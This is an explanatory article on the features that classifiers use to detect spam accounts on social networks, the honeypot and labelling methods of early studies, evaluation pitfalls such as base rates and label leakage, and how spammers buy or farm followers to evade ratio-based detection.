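# Features used to detect spam on social networks, and how spammers evade them

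## How a classifier recognises spam from features

Spam on a social network is unsolicited content that someone pushes at people for gain, though definitions vary. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) counts any attempt to manipulate an online system with unwanted content for the spammer's benefit, including fake product reviews and political propaganda. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes spam as content that people share in deceptive or annoying ways, typically to build an audience they can make money from. The *Authenticity* rules (2025) of X, formerly Twitter, ban posting in a "bulk, duplicative, irrelevant or unsolicited manner". Researchers did much of their work on spam on that network because most of its profiles were public.

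X told British MPs that it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for breaking its rules on manipulation and spam (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*). Facebook removed 157 million pieces of spam in the last quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2026, *Scam Protection Center*). People cannot check this volume by hand, so platforms rely on classifiers. A feature is a number or a yes/no value computed from an account or a message, such as the share of an account's messages that contain a link. A feature-based classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to combine features into a verdict of spam or not spam.

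Ferrara names advertising and fraud as the main purposes of email spam, and both carried over to social networks. Some schemes make money less directly. In one that US regulators exposed in 2015, spammers praised certain stocks on Twitter so that automated trading programs would buy them.

Spam usually reaches its victims through the feed. Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna (2010), in *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks*, ran 900 honeypot accounts, set up to attract spammers and record what they do. Of the spam accounts that made contact, 504 posted to their own feeds, so the spam appeared in front of anyone who had accepted a friend request or followed back. Another 20 sent private messages, eight wrote directly to individual victims, mostly on their profile pages, and ten only displayed the spam on their own profiles and waited for visitors. Replies, mentions and trending hashtags carry spam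 to people with no connection to the sender, and X bans the bulk use of each. Wang, Zubiaga and colleagues (2015), in *Making the Most of Tweet-Inherent Features for Social Spam Detection on Twitter*, found such spam when they collected tweets by keyword. Spammers had put the popular words into unrelated messages, so the spam reached anyone tracking the topic.

A spam account is used mainly to push unsolicited content at people for gain, whether software or a person runs it. A bot is an account run by software. Many bots are not spam accounts. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) mentions news bots and bots that help in emergencies, along with "cyborgs", which people and software run together. Studies often blur this distinction. Stringhini and colleagues assumed that software ran most spam accounts and used the two terms interchangeably. Some recent studies label accounts only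 as bot or human, so their results bear on spam indirectly.

Compromised accounts are harder to detect because the spammer has taken over an account whose age, followers and old posts are all genuine. The useful signal is then a sudden change in behaviour, according to *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026). Unwelcome advertising, by contrast, can be legitimate. X's *Developer Agreement* allows automated accounts to send affiliate links, which earn the sender a commission, if the user asked for a recommendation and the sender discloses the relationship. Paying for an advertisement proves little about whether it is legitimate, since Meta reports removing over 159 million scam ads in 2025 (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

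Spam differs from legitimate activity in consent, ownership and motive, and no feature measures any of these. For example, a feature can record that 90% of an account's messages contain links, but the classifier has to infer whether the followers wanted those links.

### Judging a message or judging an account

A message-level classifier labels a single message as spam or not, while an account-level classifier uses an account's activity over time to label the account as a spam account or not.

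A platform that classifies individual messages can score each one as soon as someone posts it, and an outside researcher needs only the message itself. Wang and colleagues classified individual tweets because Twitter limited their data requests, and fetching the history of every author in a busy topic would have taken too many. Each tweet came with its author's follower count, number of accounts followed, account age and total posts at the time. Computing features from this author data took 0.0057 seconds per thousand tweets on an ordinary processor, compared with 21 seconds for features that measured the sentiment of the text.

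Classifying each message on its own leaves less evidence to work with. One link is ordinary, and so is one sentence that somebody else has also written. The same link in forty of an account's last fifty messages is much stronger evidence of spam, but only a classifier with access to the history can count it. That history takes time to build up, and the account sends spam in the meantime. Most of the spam accounts that Stringhini and colleagues observed sent fewer than 20 messages in total, and those on Twitter survived for 31 days on average.

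Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much performance a classifier loses when it sees one tweet instead of a whole account. They took two existing collections of spam and legitimate accounts, kept one random tweet from each account, and compared their results with those of the original account-level studies. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a classifier for catching spam and for being right when it flags something. They scored 0.946 on one collection and 0.831 on the other, against 0.983 and 0.884 for the account-level studies. The loss was only four or five points, but the experiment was closer to judging an account from one tweet than to judging a message on its own. On the first collection, the score depended mostly on the snapshot of the author, which made message-level detection look better than it would have otherwise. Without the snapshot, no combination of features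 scored above 0.782. The labels also came from the accounts, so a harmless tweet by a spam account counted as spam.

Some systems combine features of the message with features of its author. *EGGS* (2020), a framework for detecting social network spam, scores each message separately but also uses features of the author's behaviour, which it computes only from the author's earlier messages.

### From examples to a verdict

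Feature-based classifiers are all built in much the same way. The first step is to collect examples and label each one before training. In Katyal's recent study of Twitter bots, human reviewers looked at the profiles of 2,432 accounts and labelled 1,045 as bots and 1,387 as human. Other studies take labels from honeypot accounts, blacklists of malicious links or the platform's own suspensions. The classifier learns to reproduce the labels it is given, including any mistakes. This is a serious worry with human reviewers. Cresci describes an experiment in which people recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones.

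The next step is to compute the features, which turns each account into a row of numbers. Katyal used 24 features of the account, such as its age, posts per day and the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and 12 of the text. The only strict rule is that a feature must be available when the classifier makes its decision. Wang and colleagues left out the number of retweets because a newly posted tweet has none.

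Training then fits the classifier to the labelled rows. The most common algorithm in this field is the random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on the features. It might test whether an account is less than 1,900 days old, then whether it follows more than five times as many accounts as follow it, and continue until it reaches a group of training examples that are nearly all spam or nearly all legitimate. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A forest reduces this problem by growing each tree on a different random sample of the examples and considering only a few randomly chosen features at each test, so that the trees make different mistakes. The share of trees that vote "spam" is the score. Katyal's forest had 300 trees.

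A support vector machine treats each example as a point in a space with one axis per feature. It looks for the boundary that separates spam from legitimate examples with the widest possible gap on either side, while tolerating some points that fall in the wrong place. The side a new example falls on determines its class, and its distance from the boundary is its score. A function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve. Since distances depend on units, the features need a common scale, or a follower count in the thousands would outweigh a ratio between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from −1 to 1. In their tests, the random forest had a higher F1 score than the support vector machine on both collections, with 0.946 against 0.830 on one and 0.831 against 0.780 on the other.

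A classifier may simply memorise its training examples, so researchers need to test it on examples it has not seen. They can hold back, say, 30% of the data, or use cross-validation, which makes better use of a small collection. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and report the average result. All ten parts come from the same collection, gathered in the same period by the same method, so the average estimates how the classifier would do on more accounts of that kind, but does not account for drift, the change over time in how spam looks.

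The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels something as spam. A low threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate users. The right setting depends on what happens to flagged content or accounts. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes sending flagged content either to human reviewers or straight to automatic action, depending on the model's past accuracy. X can also lock an account until its owner solves a puzzle, which disrupts a legitimate user far less than a suspension.

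### Measuring the mistakes

Four measures describe how well a classifier performs. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of spam that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts or messages that it wrongly marks as spam. Precision is the share of items marked as spam that are spam. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both worsen when legitimate items are marked as spam, but they have different denominators. F1 combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

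Unlike these measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random spam item above a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Katyal's forest reached an AUC of 0.977 from account features and 0.830 from text features. Given one random bot and one random human, it would rank the pair wrongly about one time in 43 using account features and about one time in six using text features.

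AUC also does not reflect how rare spam is, which matters in practice. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts are spam, and a classifier has a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 4%. It catches 700 of the 1,000 spam accounts but also flags 3,960 of the 99,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is 700 out of 4,660, or 15%, so about 85% of the accounts it flags belong to ordinary users.

Now test the same classifier on 50,000 spam accounts and 50,000 legitimate ones. It flags 35,000 and 2,000, and precision is 95%. Nothing about the classifier has changed. In general, if *s* is the share of spam, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate,

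precision = *sD* / (*sD* + (1 − *s*)*F*).

When the share of spam accounts *s* is small, legitimate accounts outnumber spam so heavily that even a modest false positive rate *F* means most flagged accounts are legitimate. To reach 90% precision in the 1% example while catching 700 spam accounts, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 78 legitimate accounts, a false positive rate of 0.08%.

The same arithmetic reverses the ranking of two published results. Wang and colleagues' random forest had its highest F1 on a collection with roughly equal amounts of spam and legitimate tweets, where it caught 95.0% of the spam at 94.1% precision. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 6.4%. On another collection, with ten legitimate tweets for each spam tweet, it caught only 71.6% of the spam but at 99.3% precision, which implies a false positive rate near 0.05%. At these rates, in a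 stream where 1% of tweets are spam, precision would be about 13% for the first result and 93% for the second. The 0.05% estimate is based on only a few errors and could easily be off by half, but the second result would still have much higher precision.

The rate of spam depends on where it is measured. Stringhini and colleagues' classifier flagged 102 of 40,000 randomly chosen Twitter profiles, about 0.25%. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025, though a fake account need not send spam. The assumed rate of 1% is between these figures. A classifier with 15% precision could not be trusted to remove accounts by itself, but it could choose which ones a human should review first. For comparison, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, Meta puts the precision of its removals,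 across all kinds of violation, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

These classifiers use five families of features. The suspicious values in the table are made up as examples. A spammer who knows about a feature may change their behaviour to make that feature look legitimate, which is called evasion.

| Family | Example of a feature | A value that would raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
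| Relationships | Following-to-follower ratio: accounts followed divided by followers | 2,000 followed, 40 followers: a ratio of 50 |
| Links | URL ratio: share of an account's messages that contain a link | 45 of 50 messages: 0.9 |
| Repeated text | Message similarity: how much an account's messages repeat one another's words | One sentence, sent 30 times with a different username each time |
| Hashtags and replies | Number of hashtags in a message | Six unrelated trending hashtags in one message |
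| Account history and automation | Posts per day since the account opened | 300 a day from a two-week-old account |

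## How the first studies collected and labelled spam

Researchers who wanted to train a spam classifier in 2010 first had to find spam accounts. Some set traps for spammers, some read tweets by hand, and others traced accounts from links that security tools had marked as malicious. These methods collected different kinds of spam, so the accuracy figures from those years are hard to compare.

### Trap accounts

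Webb and Caverlee's *Social Honeypots* (2008) brought honeypots from computer security to social networks. Their team put 51 profiles on MySpace, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C., and received unsolicited friend requests from 1,570 profiles over four months. Spam accounts are rare, so reading random profiles finds very few of them. Honeypots help because honest users have little reason to contact a profile with no friends or history.

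Stringhini and colleagues tested that reasoning on a larger scale, with 300 honeypot accounts each on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter. To make the accounts look ordinary, they collected names and ages from thousands of real profiles in many countries and mixed them to create new identities. The accounts sent no friend requests and accepted every request they received. Scripts checked the accounts for 12 months on Facebook and 11 on the other two networks, visiting about one every two minutes so that the networks would not detect the automation and delete the accounts.

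| Network | Accounts that made contact | Of these, spam accounts | Messages received | Of these, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3,831 | 173 (5%) | 72,431 | 3,882 (5%) |
| MySpace | 22 | 8 (36%) | 25 | 0 |
| Twitter | 397 | 361 (91%) | 13,113 | 11,338 (86%) |

Contact with a honeypot account was strong evidence of spam on Twitter but weak evidence on Facebook, where many users added strangers to look popular. Some honeypots also happened to share a name with a real person, whose friends then contacted the honeypot. Once a legitimate user had added a honeypot, Facebook suggested it to that user's friends, which brought in more legitimate requests.

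Contact alone was not enough to label an account as spam, so the researchers checked the profiles by hand. They noticed traits that the spam accounts shared and turned these into six features. Three were the following-to-follower ratio, the URL ratio and message similarity. They also used the number of messages sent, because most of the spam accounts had sent few, and the number of friends, because they expected spam accounts to have few. The sixth feature measured how often first names repeated among an account's friends, since some Facebook spam accounts seemed to choose whom to contact from lists of names.

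The researchers trained a random forest for Facebook on the 173 spam accounts and 827 legitimate profiles from the Los Angeles area. It could not use the following-to-follower ratio, because Facebook does not show how many requests a user has sent. In ten-fold cross-validation, the false positive rate was 2% and the classifier missed 1% of the spam accounts. The researchers then ran it on 790,951 profiles from Los Angeles and New York, where it flagged 130, seven of them wrongly. They also read 100 of the unflagged profiles and found no spam. This was an easy test because the profiles came from Facebook's geographic networks, and none of the spam accounts that had contacted the honeypots belonged to one.

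The Twitter experiment was more informative. The researchers trained a classifier on 500 spam and 500 legitimate accounts, dropping the first-name feature because it barely differed between the two groups. In cross-validation, the classifier had a false positive rate of 2.5% and missed 3% of the spam accounts. Twitter limited the researchers to 20,000 data requests an hour, so they searched for accounts that used the same words as spam accounts they had already caught, and added accounts that the public reported. Between March and June 2010 they checked 135,834 profiles and flagged 15,932. Twitter reviewed the list, reported 75 as mistakes and deleted the rest, which puts precision at 99.5%.

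Searching for likely spam could have made the classifier look more accurate than it was, so the researchers also ran it on 40,000 randomly chosen profiles. It flagged 102 of them, and only one was a mistake.

These results do not match the cross-validation. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, the classifier should have wrongly flagged about 1,000 of the 40,000 random profiles. It wrongly flagged far fewer, and it is not obvious why. It also missed more spam than expected. The researchers read 100 of the profiles that the classifier had passed as legitimate in the main run, and six were spam accounts. If 6% of all the unflagged profiles were spam, the classifier caught 15,857 spam accounts and missed about 7,200, a detection rate of about 69% instead of the 97% measured in cross-validation. Because the sample was small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to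 86%, but even 86% is well below 97%.

Lee, Caverlee and Webb (2010), in *Uncovering Social Spammers*, used the profiles that the 51 MySpace honeypots had attracted and set up new honeypots on Twitter, which collected 500 accounts in August and September 2009. On MySpace, with 627 spam and 388 legitimate profiles, their best classifier was 99.2% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.7%. The most useful evidence was the wording of the "About Me" text, which contained the sales pitch.

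Lee and colleagues had only 272 labelled accounts on Twitter, which they divided into spammers, legitimate users and "promoters", who mix advertisements with harmless tweets. Accuracy was 89%. Account age, the words of the tweets and the number of links per tweet separated the groups best, while the following-to-follower ratio, central to Stringhini and colleagues' design, was one of the weaker features. Lee and colleagues tried more than sixty algorithms on each network and reported the best ten, so the top figures are probably partly due to luck. Precision was lower on unlabelled profiles, at about 70% on MySpace and between 75% and 82% on Twitter.

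Lee, Eoff and Caverlee's *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011) used 60 Twitter honeypots and collected 36,000 candidate spam accounts in seven months, about 600 per honeypot. Stringhini and colleagues' 300 Twitter honeypots had attracted little more than one each. Differences in honeypot behaviour may explain part of the gap. Stringhini and colleagues kept theirs passive, whereas some of the honeypots in the 2010 study by Lee, Caverlee and Webb had posted tweets.

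### Reading tweets by hand

In *Detecting Spammers on Twitter* (2010), Benevenuto, Magno and colleagues looked for spammers among users who had tweeted about three trending topics of 2009, where they expected to find spam: the death of Michael Jackson, the singer Susan Boyle and the weekly hashtag #musicmonday. Volunteers read the tweets and marked users as spammers if they posted links unrelated to the rest of the tweet. Of the 8,207 users they labelled, 355 (4.3%) were spammers.

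The researchers then kept all 355 spammers and 710 randomly chosen other users, computed 62 attributes for each, and trained a support vector machine. It detected 70.1% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the others, so about 91% of the accounts it flagged in this reduced collection were spammers. At the same rates, it would detect about 249 spammers among the original 8,207 users but also flag about 283 legitimate users, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be legitimate.

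A support vector machine can be trained to give missed spammers more or less weight than wrongly flagged users, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold. At the strictest setting that Benevenuto and colleagues reported, the classifier caught 43.7% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the other users. At the most lenient, it caught 81.3% and wrongly flagged 17.9%. Among the 8,207 users, moving from the strict setting to a middle one would catch about 94 more spammers and wrongly flag about 260 more people. Moving from there to the lenient setting would catch only about 40 more spammers and wrongly flag more than 1,100 additional people.

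They also ranked the attributes with the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the values for spammers and other users depart from what one would expect if the attribute and the label were unrelated. These were the ten strongest:

| Rank | Attribute | Family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of tweets with links | Links |
| 2 | Age of the account | Account history |
| 3 | Average number of links per tweet | Links |
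| 4 | Followers divided by accounts followed | Relationships |
| 5 | Share of tweets that are replies | Hashtags and replies |
| 6 | Number of replies sent | Hashtags and replies |
| 7 | Number of replies received | Hashtags and replies |
| 8 | Number of accounts followed | Relationships |
| 9 | Number of followers | Relationships |
| 10 | Average number of hashtags per tweet | Hashtags and replies |

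The ranking scores each attribute separately, so it does not show how much an attribute adds to the others. For example, the first and third overlap heavily, so a classifier that already uses one gains little from the other.

Benevenuto and colleagues trained a second classifier to detect individual spam tweets. It caught 78.5% of the spam tweets and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the non-spam tweets. It caught a larger share of spam than the account-level classifier but had twice the false positive rate.

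*Don't Follow Me* (2010) used a broader sample of 25,847 users, collected over three weeks in January 2010 from Twitter's public timeline, a running sample of new tweets. The study labelled 500 accounts by reading each one's last 20 tweets and looking at its followers and the accounts it followed. Only about 1% were spam accounts. To match an outside estimate that 3% of tweets were spam, the study added accounts that other users had reported by tweeting at "@spam". It checked each one first, because many of the reports were themselves hoaxes or spam.

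Wang took his features from Twitter's published rules, under which an account could be treated as spam for following many accounts with few followers in return, repeating tweets, posting mostly links, sending unsolicited replies or misusing hashtags. His best classifier was naive Bayes, which estimates how common an account's value for each feature is among spam accounts and among legitimate ones, then multiplies these estimates as if the features were independent. Its precision and detection rate were both 91.7%. A support vector machine caught only 25% of the spam, a decision tree 33% and a neural network 42%.

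These percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the collection contained only twelve spam accounts, close to the 3% Wang was aiming for. If so, Naive Bayes caught eleven of them and the support vector machine caught three, but twelve accounts are too few to rank the algorithms with any confidence. Wang's companion paper, *Detecting Spam Bots in Online Social Networking Sites* (2010), reports the same scores, although its list of features leaves out hashtags.

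When Wang applied naive Bayes to the whole collection, it flagged 392 accounts, and he judged 348 of them to be spam, a precision of 89%. He did not look for spam among the other roughly 25,000 accounts, so the share of all spam accounts it caught is unknown.

### Malicious links, campaigns and suspensions

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, labelled spam more narrowly because they wanted the most harmful accounts. They collected nearly 486,000 Twitter accounts with up to 40 recent tweets each, followed every link to its final destination, and scanned the destinations for phishing and malware. In 2,933 accounts, more than 10% of the tweets contained a malicious link. The researchers spent several days reading these accounts and labelled 2,060 as spam. They then retested other teams' classifiers, including Wang's, on the collection.

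Human readers removed three in ten of the accounts that had repeatedly posted malicious links, so even repeated links were not a reliable label without a human check. One likely reason is that ordinary people also post such links, either because they were fooled or because someone had taken over their accounts. *@spam* (2010), a study of 25 million links on Twitter, found that 8% led to phishing, malware or scam pages listed on popular blacklists. Its evidence suggested that these links came from compromised accounts.

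Gao, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting and Characterizing Social Spam Campaigns*, looked for spam campaigns on Facebook instead of individual spammers. They started with 187 million wall posts, which are messages people leave on one another's profiles, and discarded every post without a link. They then grouped the remaining posts that led to the same destination or had nearly the same text, and counted a group as a spam campaign if many accounts had taken part and the posts came in quick succession. This gave about 200,000 malicious posts from more than 57,000 accounts. Over 97% of those accounts were compromised, and fewer than 3% were fakes made for spamming.

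Stringhini and colleagues' honeypots had therefore sampled a different population on the same network. They attracted accounts that sent friend requests to strangers, which Facebook deleted after four days on average. A classifier trained on such accounts can use their small numbers of friends and messages as evidence of spam, but these features are little help in detecting compromised accounts.

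Another option is to label accounts as spammers if the platform suspended them. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (2011) identified 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. These accounts had sent 80 million of the 1.8 billion tweets in the collection. Only 8% of the links they posted appeared on blacklists, so a blacklist would have missed most of this spam. Labels based on suspensions also miss any spammers Twitter failed to catch.

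| Study | What counted as spam | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stringhini and colleagues | Contact with a honeypot account, confirmed by hand; on Twitter, also accounts picked from the public timeline | Most accounts that never approach strangers |
| Benevenuto and colleagues | Links unrelated to the tweets that carried them, on three trending topics | Spam without links |
| Wang | One reader's judgement of 20 tweets and the account's followers | Accounts whose recent tweets look harmless |
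| Yang and colleagues | Phishing or malware links in over 10% of tweets, confirmed by hand | Unwanted advertising with harmless links |
| Gao and colleagues | Similar posts with links, sent by many accounts in a short time | Small or slow campaigns |
| Grier and colleagues | Suspension by Twitter | Spam that Twitter missed |

### When the label contains the answer

A test of a feature is fair only if the labels do not depend on that feature. Suppose a researcher collects spam examples by looking for accounts that post many links, trains a classifier on them, and finds that the URL ratio separates spam from legitimate accounts very well. The selection method guaranteed this result because it excluded spam accounts that post few links.

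Stringhini and colleagues chose some of their Twitter spam examples using features that they then gave to the classifier. Their honeypots had attracted 361 spam accounts on Twitter, so at least 139 of the 500 spam examples must have come from the public timeline. The researchers added these to make the examples more varied, choosing accounts that stood out on at least one of three features: the following-to-follower ratio, the URL ratio and message similarity. The classifier used all three, with the following-to-follower ratio in a modified form. A spam account with ordinary values on all three could not be added this way, so cross-validation could not show whether the classifier would miss such accounts. This may partly explain why the classifier appeared to miss 3% of spam in cross-validation and far more in the live run.

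The honeypot examples have a milder version of the same problem. A passive honeypot on Twitter generally catches only accounts that follow it, so the method favours accounts that follow many strangers, and those tend to have a high following-to-follower ratio. It would rarely catch spam accounts like the ones Wang found, which followed nobody and reached people through replies and mentions.

In Benevenuto and colleagues' study, only users who posted links could be labelled spammers, and the share of tweets with links was the strongest attribute. The ranking is still informative, because plenty of legitimate users post links too and the volunteers judged whether each link fitted its tweet. But the label excluded spam without links, so such spam could not count against the attribute. Yang and colleagues went further by labelling accounts as spam only if their URL ratio was above 0.1. Gao and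 colleagues used repeated text and bursts of activity to help define spam, so the same caution applies to using their posts to test whether those features help detect it.

Human labelling does not remove the problem if the labeller looks at the same evidence as the classifier. Wang labelled each account by reading its last 20 tweets and checking its followers, and his features came from those tweets and the follower counts. If he judged accounts by Twitter's rules, as seems likely, the classifier was partly learning rules he had already applied by eye. Lee, Caverlee and Webb had a similar problem when they checked their MySpace results. They counted a flagged profile as spam if its "About Me" text contained sexual content or, in a separate count, advertising, and the words in that text were the classifier's strongest evidence.

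An outside review is more convincing, and the best example in these studies is Twitter's review of the 15,932 accounts that the classifier had flagged. Twitter could look at what the accounts were sending, and it had its own reasons not to delete legitimate users. Because Twitter reviewed only flagged accounts, its review supports the precision figure but doesn't show how much spam the classifier missed. The only evidence on missed spam comes from 100 unflagged profiles that the researchers read themselves.

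## Friend requests, followers and the ratio between them

Spam accounts usually build an audience by following strangers or sending them friend requests. Most of those strangers do not respond. Stringhini and colleagues expected this, since nobody knows a spam account in real life, and found it in their Twitter data. In one campaign, each spam account followed 460 people on average, and 87 followed back (19%). In another, each followed 1,787 on average, and 112 followed back (6%).

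The most direct feature would compare the requests an account sent with the requests that people accepted. Stringhini and colleagues approximated this on Twitter with the following-to-follower ratio, which needs only two numbers that every public profile shows:

*R* = accounts followed / followers

An account's following and follower counts only approximate how many people it has followed and how many followed it back, because the first leaves out anyone the account has since unfollowed and the second includes people who found the account by themselves.

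The ratio also misjudges some legitimate users. Someone who uses Twitter to read the news may follow thousands of newspapers and journalists, few of whom follow back. To avoid flagging such people, Stringhini and colleagues divided by the number of followers a second time:

*R′* = *R* / followers = accounts followed / followers²

Suppose a news reader follows 3,000 accounts and has 300 followers, while a spam account follows 200 and has 20. Both have an *R* of 10. The news reader's *R′* is 10/300, or about 0.03, and the spam account's is 10/20, or 0.5.

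The correction separates these two because it treats having many followers as a sign of legitimacy, so it penalizes newcomers. A person who joined last week, follows 40 accounts and has four followers also has an *R* of 10, but an *R′* of 2.5, five times the spam account's. Squaring the follower count also means that each extra follower lowers *R′* by a larger proportion than *R*, so a spammer who can get followers gains more from them.

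Wang used a variant that he called reputation:

reputation = followers / (followers + accounts followed)

The news reader and the spam account both score 0.09. Reputation equals 1 / (1 + *R*), so it ranks accounts in the reverse order of *R* and adds no information. It is convenient because it always lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 for an account with no followers, whereas *R* would require dividing by zero. A decision tree can make the same splits with either one, but the choice can affect a support vector machine.

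### What only the platform can see

Friendship on Facebook is mutual and refused requests are not publicly visible, so an outsider who sees an account with 100 friends cannot tell whether it sent 120 requests or 400.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) had the missing data for *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. (Their lead author, Zhi Yang, is not the Chao Yang who led *Die Free or Live Hard?*) "Sybil" is the security term for a false identity that lets one person act as many. Renren, a site similar to Facebook that had 120 million users and was then the largest social network in China, gave them access to its logs, along with 1,000 ordinary accounts and 1,000 fake ones. Volunteers checked the labels by reading profiles, messages and shared links. The fake accounts mostly existed to spread advertisements.

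On average, people accepted 79% of the friend requests that ordinary users sent and 26% of those from fake accounts, which fits Stringhini and colleagues' assumption that strangers refuse most requests. The fake accounts may have been accepted as often as they were partly because their operators chose photos and targets with care. About 77% of the fake accounts had female profiles, compared with 47% of Renren's users, and they tended to send requests to popular people, who are more used to hearing from strangers.

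In the logs, limiting accounts to sending 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fake accounts without flagging any ordinary ones. The requests that accounts received were less useful. About 80% of the fake accounts accepted every request, but they received so few that collecting enough evidence to classify them would take a long time.

The last of the four features was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among an account's friends who are also friends with each other. Ordinary people befriend classmates and coworkers who already know one another. Zhi Yang and colleagues calculated the coefficient over each account's first 50 friends and found averages of 0.0386 for ordinary users and 0.0006 for fake accounts.

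They then compared a support vector machine with a simple rule that combined an acceptance rate below 50%, a clustering coefficient below 0.01 and a limit on request frequency. (The paper gives the last condition as fewer than 20 requests, which is probably a misprint, since it also found that accounts above 20 were fake.) The rule caught 98.7% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The support vector machine caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

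Renren's older methods had already caught all 1,000 of these fake accounts, so the test could not show how well the rule would catch fakes that those methods missed. The live results are more persuasive. Between August 2010 and February 2011, Renren found and banned about 100,000 accounts using a version of the rule that adjusted its own thresholds. With features this strong, a three-part rule did as well as a trained classifier. Outside researchers cannot see refused requests, so they have to rely on the public ratio.

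### Where spammers get followers

*Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* by Yang, Harkreader and Gu (the longer version of *Die Free or Live Hard?*) describes three ways spammers gain followers. They can buy them, exchange them with other users through websites set up for the purpose, or create fake accounts to follow the ones that send spam. Spammers do this to evade classifiers, but also to reach more people, because once an account followed 2,000 others, Twitter limited how many more it could follow based on how many followers it had.

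Suppose the spam account in the earlier example buys 180 followers, so that it has 200 followers and follows 200 accounts. The purchase would have cost under ten dollars at the prices Chao Yang and colleagues found. *R* falls from 10 to 1, and *R′* falls from 0.5 to 0.005, which is lower than the news reader's. The correction that protected the news reader therefore also makes bought followers more effective at disguising a spam account.

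To test whether spammers raised their follower counts to evade detection, Chao Yang and colleagues looked at the spam accounts that four earlier classifiers had missed. In follower count and ratio, these accounts resembled ordinary users more than other spam accounts, which the researchers took as a sign of evasion. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that relies on the ratio will mostly miss spam accounts with ordinary ratios, whether or not anyone bought followers for them. The open trade in followers shows that spammers could buy them, but not how many of the missed accounts had bought followers.

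For *Fame for sale* (2015), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues bought 3,000 followers from three sellers in 2013 and compared 1,950 of them with 1,950 accounts belonging to verified people. The two groups followed almost the same number of accounts, 451 on average for the fakes and 466 for the people, but the fakes had an average of 18 followers and the people had 916. Buying followers therefore moves the lopsided ratio from the customer to the accounts the seller supplies. If the platform removes those accounts, the customer loses the followers. Twitter suspended 155 of the 1,000 accounts from one seller almost immediately.

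Finding fake followers with a fixed ratio is harder than the averages suggest. One rule, from a company that sold a fake-follower checker, flags accounts that follow at least 50 others for each follower they have. It almost never flagged a real person, but it caught only 16% of the fakes. *R′* worked much better as a feature for classifiers. Cresci and colleagues measured its information gain, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. It scored 0.733, where 1 would mean perfect separation with equal numbers of fakes and people.

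Spammers also exploited the demand for followers. In *Think before RT*, Antonakaki, Polakis and colleagues collected tweets on trending topics in early 2014 and found campaigns that promised to increase people's follower counts. The campaigns' sites tricked users into granting access to their accounts. Most of the tweets promoting the sites came from hijacked accounts, whose ratios don't help detect the spam.

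### Farming followers from real people

Spammers can also get followers without paying, by following people who habitually follow back. Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues measured this in *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network* (2012), using a complete copy of Twitter's network from August 2009, with 55 million accounts and nearly two billion follow links. They counted an account as a spammer if Twitter had suspended it by February 2011 and it had posted at least one blacklisted link. The 41,352 accounts that met both conditions had together followed more than 15 million users, over a quarter of the network.

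About 1.4 million users followed at least one of these spam accounts, and 82% of them had been followed by a spam account first. A group of 100,000 users supplied 60% of the follow links that the spammers received, and on average they followed back 80% of the spam accounts that followed them. Most of the group were real and popular, and 71% had more than 1,000 followers, compared with fewer than 0.3% of random users. The researchers had expected the spammers' followers to be mainly inexperienced users with small audiences, along with other fake accounts. Many in the group were marketers, bloggers and businesses, and it also included Barack Obama's campaign account. They followed back to build their own audiences.

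As a result, the spam accounts had a median of 35 followers, against seven for a random sample of users. A classifier that treats a small number of followers as a sign of spam would have rated the typical random user as more suspicious than the typical spammer. To test how easily anyone could gain such followers, Ghosh and colleagues opened an account with no profile details, posted two tweets and followed 500 of the 100,000 users. Within three days, 65 of them (13%) had followed back. The rate in the older data was 80%, but those follows had built up over a much longer period.

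The practice later became more organised. Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024), in *#TeamFollowBack*, used five blank accounts to follow people on Twitter and recorded who followed back. In a random sample of active users, 3.3% did. The researchers then worked outwards through the followers of those who had responded, and 39% of these followed back. They found 12 communities, some commercial and some political, and in 11 of them at least 97% of the follow links were mutual.

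Many of these accounts were probably automated. The researchers followed 2,628 of them again from accounts named "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK", which had a stop sign as the profile picture and a message asking anyone who was not a malicious bot to stay away. Even so, 44% followed back. Twitter suspended only 6.3% of the follow-back accounts during the two years of the study. A spam account in such a community can acquire a balanced ratio without paying anyone, though following back is not spam in itself and many of the accounts may never have sent any.

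A spammer who farms followers gains fewer potential victims than the count suggests, because people who follow back to build their own audience have little reason to read the spammer's posts. Followers who didn't read the posts still had some value, because search engines ranked tweets partly by how well connected their authors were. Among the spam accounts that Ghosh and colleagues identified, 304 were in the top 100,000 users by PageRank, which gives an account more weight if well-connected accounts follow it.

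### When the ratio points the wrong way

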